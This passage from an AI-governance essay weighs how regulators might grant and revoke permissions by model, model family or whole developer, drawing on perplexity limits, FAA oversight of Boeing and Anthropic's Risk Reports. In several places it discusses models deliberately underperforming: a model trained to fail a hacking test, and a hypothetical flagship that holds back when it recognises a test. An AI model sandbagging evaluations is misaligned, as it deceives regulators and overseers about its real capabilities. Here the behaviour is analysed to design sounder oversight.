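The most serious problem is that loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes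 that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

Kaplan also argues that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. This is the same trick as teaching a model to fail a hacking test, and it would require almost no resources. The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't behave as intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

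The level of ability that a given perplexity indicates also changes over time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that the ability of open-weight models with the same perplexity has risen about 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed for the leading labs, but if it held, a permanent perplexity limit would at best halve the speed of progress. A regulator that approved such a limit would need to tighten it regularly to keep the permitted ability constant.

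Comparing companies is even harder. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their average loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 910. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.57. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, provided that both companies used the same text and neither had trained on it.

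Much of this dispute is about the context of use. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and would track it alongside finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. A regulator could reasonably approve perplexity as an alarm within one company. If Tarn's next base model predicted the same secret text much better than the last one, Tarn would have to run its full set of tests before using the model. Tarn couldn't use an unchanged perplexity as a reason to skip any of those tests.

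## Combining units and setting developer-wide conditions

A developer with an approved method could still delete a bad result or fail to secure a model's weights against theft. These failings of the company would undermine a permission for a model, a model family or a domain just as badly. A regulator could therefore make the whole company the unit of permission, or it could set conditions for the company and grant narrower permissions to developers that meet them.

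### The case for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) is probably the fullest argument for focusing on companies. It proposes that a law on frontier AI should apply to a developer based on the characteristics of the company rather than the properties of its models. For example, the law could cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

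Much of their case is about the weakness of thresholds based on models. Laws often use the computing power used in training as a proxy for danger. But OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, got better results by using more computing power on each answer. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Training compute is also hard to count. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include failed training runs, or the computing power used to produce synthetic training data. A company's annual spending is easier to measure and changes more slowly.

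A threshold based on dangerous behaviour would have a different defect, because a developer could keep the law from applying to it by not looking for the behaviour.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe dangers that no rule about models would catch. A developer might guard a powerful training technique so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might quietly abolish the internal body that should prevent both. Danger can also arise when a developer connects models that don't look alarming separately. One might be a skilled autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, and the other a much weaker model that has the knowledge but can't act on it.

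Regulating the company also avoids the need to decide what counts as a new model. A developer could report any major new abilities at regular intervals, and also report whenever it made a decision that substantially raised the risk, whether it called that decision a release, an update or something else. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that under such a rule, "nothing of legal significance turns on drawing the boundaries between different models".

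This is a good argument about whom the law should cover, but it does little to settle what should require permission. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the rules open, and these could range from simple disclosure to supervision as close as a nuclear plant's. For example, a law could cover Tarn because of its spending and still require it to seek approval for every model.

Some of their reasoning even counts against a company-wide permission. The boundaries between models may not matter for disclosure, but a regulator needs them to withdraw permission for one model and keep it for the rest. And if Tarn could lose its permission for everything by finding one dangerous ability, it would have a strong reason not to look, which is the same bad incentive they see in thresholds based on dangerous behaviour.

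They answer the likely objection that a developer could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and there are so few frontier developers that such a split would be obvious. A permission should likewise cover all companies under common control, so that Tarn couldn't move a suspended model to a sister company. They have no good answer for a world in which small developers can also build very dangerous models, and a system of permissions wouldn't solve that problem either.

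### The price of withdrawing everything

Suppose the regulator suspects that Tarn's assessment of one Heron model understates the danger. If the suspicion is right, leaving the permission in place will cause an expected $1 billion of harm. Putting a model under the default obligations costs $50 million in delays and lost use, so doing this for all six costs $300 million.

Revoking permission is worthwhile once the probability that the suspicion is right exceeds the loss from revoking divided by the harm from leaving a faulty model in use. This threshold is 5% for the one model. It rises to 30% if the regulator can only revoke permission for the whole company, so a sensible regulator would wait for much stronger evidence while the faulty model stayed in use. Bank supervisors had this problem before they began to approve trading desks separately.

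The calculation assumes that the fault affects only one model. If all six shared it, revoking everything would be the right response, and a regulator that had to act model by model would be too slow.

### Boeing's delegation

American aviation has a company-wide permission and a record of how the regulator responded to problems. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a group inside Boeing do certification work on the agency's behalf, under an Organization Designation Authorization. The group is formally independent of the rest of the company. Its tasks include issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm at the end of production that an aircraft is safe to operate.

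Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. On 26 November 2019, the FAA told Boeing that government inspectors would issue the certificates for all new MAX aircraft. Before returning the task to Boeing, the FAA wanted the company to have working quality control, stable delivery processes and full compliance with the conditions for delegation, according to AIN (2019). In its letter, the FAA also gave the more practical reason that Boeing had a far larger backlog of undelivered aircraft than the agency had considered when it delegated the work, Fortune (2019) reported.

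In February 2022, the FAA also kept the certificates for the 787, this time because of production quality problems. Shepardson and Johnson (2022) reported that the FAA would return them once Boeing's factories consistently produced aircraft that met the FAA's design standards.

The FAA renewed Boeing's company-wide delegation for three years from 1 June 2025, when Boeing still couldn't issue certificates for MAX or 787 aircraft (FAA, 2025). Boeing resumed issuing some of them on 29 September 2025, alternating weeks with government inspectors. On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing and the inspectors had reached comparable findings over eight months. Boeing resumed issuing certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft on 20 July, while the FAA continued to inspect and audit its production.

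The FAA therefore withdrew one task, for one type of aircraft at a time. It could continue this for years because it could do the work itself. In 2019, it told AIN that it had enough inspectors for Boeing's expected deliveries. But the FAA's acting head said that March that the agency would need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do all the work it delegated (AP, *FAA Defends Its Reliance on Aircraft Makers to Certify Jets*, 2019). Those estimates cover the whole industry and came from an official defending delegation. Even so, nobody at Boeing could have taken a threat to end all delegation very seriously.

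The task the FAA took back suited the 787's problems better than the MAX's. Production faults can differ from one aircraft to the next, so a final inspection may find them. The MAX's flawed flight software was part of the approved design, so every MAX would have passed a check against that design. The FAA reviewed the design separately, which took 20 months. It also promised to inspect each new MAX in person (FAA, 2021). An AI regulator could make a similar mistake by taking over the final tests of each model when the fault was in a training process that all the models shared.

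The FAA also put pressure on Boeing without changing the authority it had delegated to the company. After a panel flew off a 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA limited production of the aircraft to 38 a month, and by summer 2026 it had raised the limit to 47, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). An AI regulator could similarly limit the number of customers for a model while it investigated.

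The alternating weeks were a sensible way to test whether Boeing deserved the task back, but they worked partly because Boeing builds dozens of aircraft a month. A developer that released six models a year would produce four in eight months, leaving two for each side to assess. It would be better for Tarn and the regulator to assess the same models without seeing each other's results.

### What a review of the whole company adds

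Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance, meaning who makes decisions and how warnings reach senior leaders. Model audits provide the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities, but they cost the most, delay releases the most, and go out of date fastest as people find new ways around safeguards. Governance audits remain valid for longer and are cheaper, partly because they don't test whether a model is dangerous. These rankings are reasoned judgements, not measurements, but they seem plausible.

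Some things are hard to judge except across a whole developer, and security is the clearest case. The same networks, suppliers and staff serve all of Tarn's models, so six separate reviews would repeat most of the work. They could still miss the theft of a training technique that belonged to no particular model.

Incentives also operate across the company. If managers' bonuses depend on launch dates, every assessment comes under the same pressure not to delay a launch. A regulator could ask Tarn to list each occasion in the past two years when its assessors wanted a delay, and to say what happened next. An empty list would mean either that the models were unusually safe or that assessors had learned not to ask for delays.

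The assessors' independence depends on who appoints them, who can dismiss them and who can edit their reports. The regulator could compare drafts with final versions. One softened conclusion might be an honest correction, but a dozen softened by the same manager, across several models and domains, would be hard to explain innocently. A reviewer who looked at only one model would miss that pattern. The regulator should also talk to junior staff. According to the FAA's 2025 statement, its inspectors check whether Boeing's employees can report safety problems without fear of retribution.

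### Anthropic's company-level reports

Anthropic already voluntarily publishes something close to a company-wide assessment. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the risks of its "models and actions". Each report covers every publicly available model, as well as internal models that Anthropic believes pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically. The first report, published in February, covered the security of model weights in its own section, which Anthropic keeps separate from its evidence about particular models.

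The reports cover the whole company but not every risk. Anthropic can include cyberattack, for example, but the policy doesn't oblige it to.

Within each report, Anthropic can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. It therefore already combines reviews of the whole developer, groups of models, single models and particular risks.

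A regulator would need more than Anthropic's internal review before it relied on the company's reports. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether an assessment is adequate. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve a report only if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create similar risks.

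Anthropic must get outside review in two situations: when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and leaves out so much that the public couldn't judge its conclusions, or when the trust requests it. The trust gained that power in April, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). About once a year, a third party also checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

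The policy also changes often. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July. If a regulator made compliance with Tarn's policy a condition of permission, Tarn could loosen the condition by editing the policy, so changes would need the regulator's consent.

### How many decisions each unit needs

Suppose five developers each release six models a year in three families, one family more than Tarn has. Each developer assesses every model in five domains, using four methods in each domain. Together they produce 600 combinations of model, domain and method a year.

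| Unit | Decisions a year | Combinations covered by each |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 600 | 1 |
| Model | 30 | 20 |
| Developer and domain | 25 | 24 |
| Developer and method | 20 | 30 |
| Model family | 15 | 40 |
| Whole developer | 5 | 120 |

A larger unit saves work only if the regulator leaves some combinations unchecked. If checking one takes ten working days and a reviewer works 200 days a year, checking all 600 would occupy 30 reviewers for a year. The regulator would need the same 30 reviewers to grant 30 model permissions, or five company permissions, if it still checked every combination they covered. With only five decisions to make, though, it would probably be more tempted to skim.

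A regulator might be able to employ thirty reviewers. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At the same ratio, five AI developers would require 75 to 100 people. But the regulator would have to compete with the developers for specialists in virology, hacking and machine learning, and it would also have to handle incidents and enforcement.

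AI could fill some of the gap, but an AI reviewer might share the blind spots of the models it assesses. A regulator would do better to use AI for work that someone can check, such as rescoring answers, comparing log files or finding changes between drafts, and leave the decision to people.

### A layered design

Suppose Tarn's regulator grants permission to use one method in one domain, such as the simulated network test for cyberattack. Tarn can rely on the result for a particular model only if it also meets requirements at other levels:

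- Tarn satisfies developer-wide conditions on security, independent assessors, complete records and prompt reporting of incidents. The regulator reviews them every year.
- The regulator has approved the method for the domain, with a stated context of use. Any developer that meets the developer-wide conditions and has qualified staff can use the method.
- Slow evidence, such as a human trial, can carry over to another model in the same family for up to a year, provided that the second model scores no higher on quick tests. A model can't pass on evidence that it borrowed, a point on which the EU's rule for reference models is unclear.
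- Every model goes through quick tests of ability and behaviour before Tarn uses it internally, and again before release. The regulator repeats a few of these at random.

If Tarn fails one of these requirements, the default obligations apply to the models and domains concerned. Basel's market risk rules have a similar structure, with tests for both the bank and the trading desk.

Suppose Tarn wants to release the cheaper Heron model. It could reuse the flagship's human trial for biological weapons if the cheaper model scored no higher on the quick biology tests. It would rerun the network test for cyberattack, because hacking ability varies more between models in the same family. It would also test the model's behaviour from scratch. If the results were good, Tarn could release the model without the regulator deciding separately on each of the 20 combinations of domain and method.

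The savings depend heavily on whether developers share methods. Four methods and five domains give at most 20 pairs to approve. The review times in the table are invented but fairly generous.

| Layer | Reviews a year | Days for each | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-wide conditions | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| Methods approved for domains | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| Carry-over within families | 15 | 10 | 150 |
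| Checks on models | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Total | 70 | | 1,750 |

If each reviewer works 200 days, that requires about nine reviewers, compared with 30 for checking every combination. But if all five developers insisted on their own version of each method, the regulator would have 100 methods to approve, and the total would rise to 4,950 days, or about 25 reviewers, eliminating most of the saving. The regulator should therefore charge developers the full cost of reviewing a private method, or review shared methods first.

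### Three failures

The design should suspend different things depending on what went wrong.

| Failure | Suspended at once | Left in place |
|---|---|---|
| The network test undercounts successes | That test for cyberattack, for every model and developer that uses it | Other methods and domains |
| The Heron flagship holds back during tests | The flagship in every domain, and any evidence its relatives borrowed from it | Methods, and relatives' own results |
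| A manager deletes results from a report | The assessment in question, and all new releases based on Tarn's own assessments | Existing models, while outsiders recheck them |

**The method fails.** An engineer discovers that the scoring program misses one successful takeover in ten. The regulator suspends the network test, which affects six of Tarn's 30 pairs of model and domain, and asks every developer where else it uses the program. Tarn corrects the old scores. The flagship's score rises from 74 to about 82, above the test's ceiling of 80, so Tarn can no longer use the test to show that the flagship's cyber risk is low. A Wren model's score rises only from 41 to about 46. Once the regulator has checked the repair, Tarn can use the test for Wren again, but the flagship needs a harder test or comes under the default obligations.

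**One model fails.** Random retesting shows that the flagship performs much better when it doesn't recognise a test, so all five of its assessments are in doubt. The three other Heron models had relied on its human trial for biological weapons and lose that evidence too, so eight pairs are now in doubt. The regulator then checks the other Heron models for the same behaviour. If they share it, the suspension extends to all 20 Heron pairs. If Wren shares it as well, the likely cause is something in Tarn's training process, and the problem is company-wide.

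**The report is dishonest.** A whistleblower reveals that a manager removed two alarming results from a biological assessment of a Wren model. The regulator immediately stops accepting that assessment. The same people handled Tarn's other reports, so the regulator can't trust those either, and Tarn may not release any new model based on its own assessments. Withdrawing all six models that day would bring back the problem of a punishment too disruptive to use, so the regulator instead gives outside reviewers 90 days to recheck the existing assessments, starting with the most dangerous models. If the regulator can't confirm a model's assessment by then, the default obligations apply to that model.

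If Tarn's own assessors had found and reported the deletion, the regulator could recheck only the reports this manager had handled. The assessors' independence would have worked as intended, and a lighter response would give other developers a reason to report their own problems.

### Where the design is weak

The recheck after a dishonest report could overwhelm the regulator. At ten days each, Tarn's 120 combinations would take 1,200 days of work. Ninety calendar days contain roughly 60 working days, so finishing in that time would take 20 reviewers, more than twice the regulator's staff under this design. Rechecking only one method for each pair of model and domain would take five reviewers. The regulator would need standing contracts with outside verifiers. Otherwise, like the FAA, it would have delegated more work than it could take back.

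More layers also mean more false alarms. If each of the four layers had an independent 5% chance of producing a false alarm about Tarn in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 19%. A large developer can afford lawyers and compliance staff to deal with false alarms. A smaller one might give up on permissions and accept the default obligations, even if its assessments were good.

The four layers are less independent than they look. If each missed a serious fault 20% of the time and the misses were unrelated, all four would miss it once in 625 cases. But a model that recognised tests could defeat the approved method, the evidence related models borrowed from it and the quick checks at the same time. That would leave only the developer-wide review, which does not include testing models.

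The worst arguments would probably be about which layer had failed. Suppose the flagship scores 60 on the network test, and a customer then uses it to break into a network that should have been far beyond it. Tarn blames the test, because losing a shared method would hurt its competitors as well. Those competitors blame Tarn's testers for giving the model too little time. The regulator suspects that the model held back. The regulator should suspend the method if Tarn is right, Tarn's permission if its competitors are right, and only the flagship if the model held back, but it may take months to find out which.

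The rules should settle in advance what happens during those months. The flagship's cyber assessment is wrong under any of these explanations, so the regulator could immediately suspend permission for it and give Tarn 30 days to show the cause. After that, the regulator could extend the suspension to every layer that Tarn hadn't ruled out. This would give Tarn a strong reason to hand over its logs quickly. But it would sometimes punish a developer for a failure that nobody understood, and Tarn would very likely challenge it in court.

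Some failures arise only when a particular test is used on a particular model. The network test might work well on every other model, and the flagship might behave normally in every other test, but the network test might still give a false result on the flagship. The regulator would then have to withdraw permission for that one combination, and would again be deciding cases one by one.
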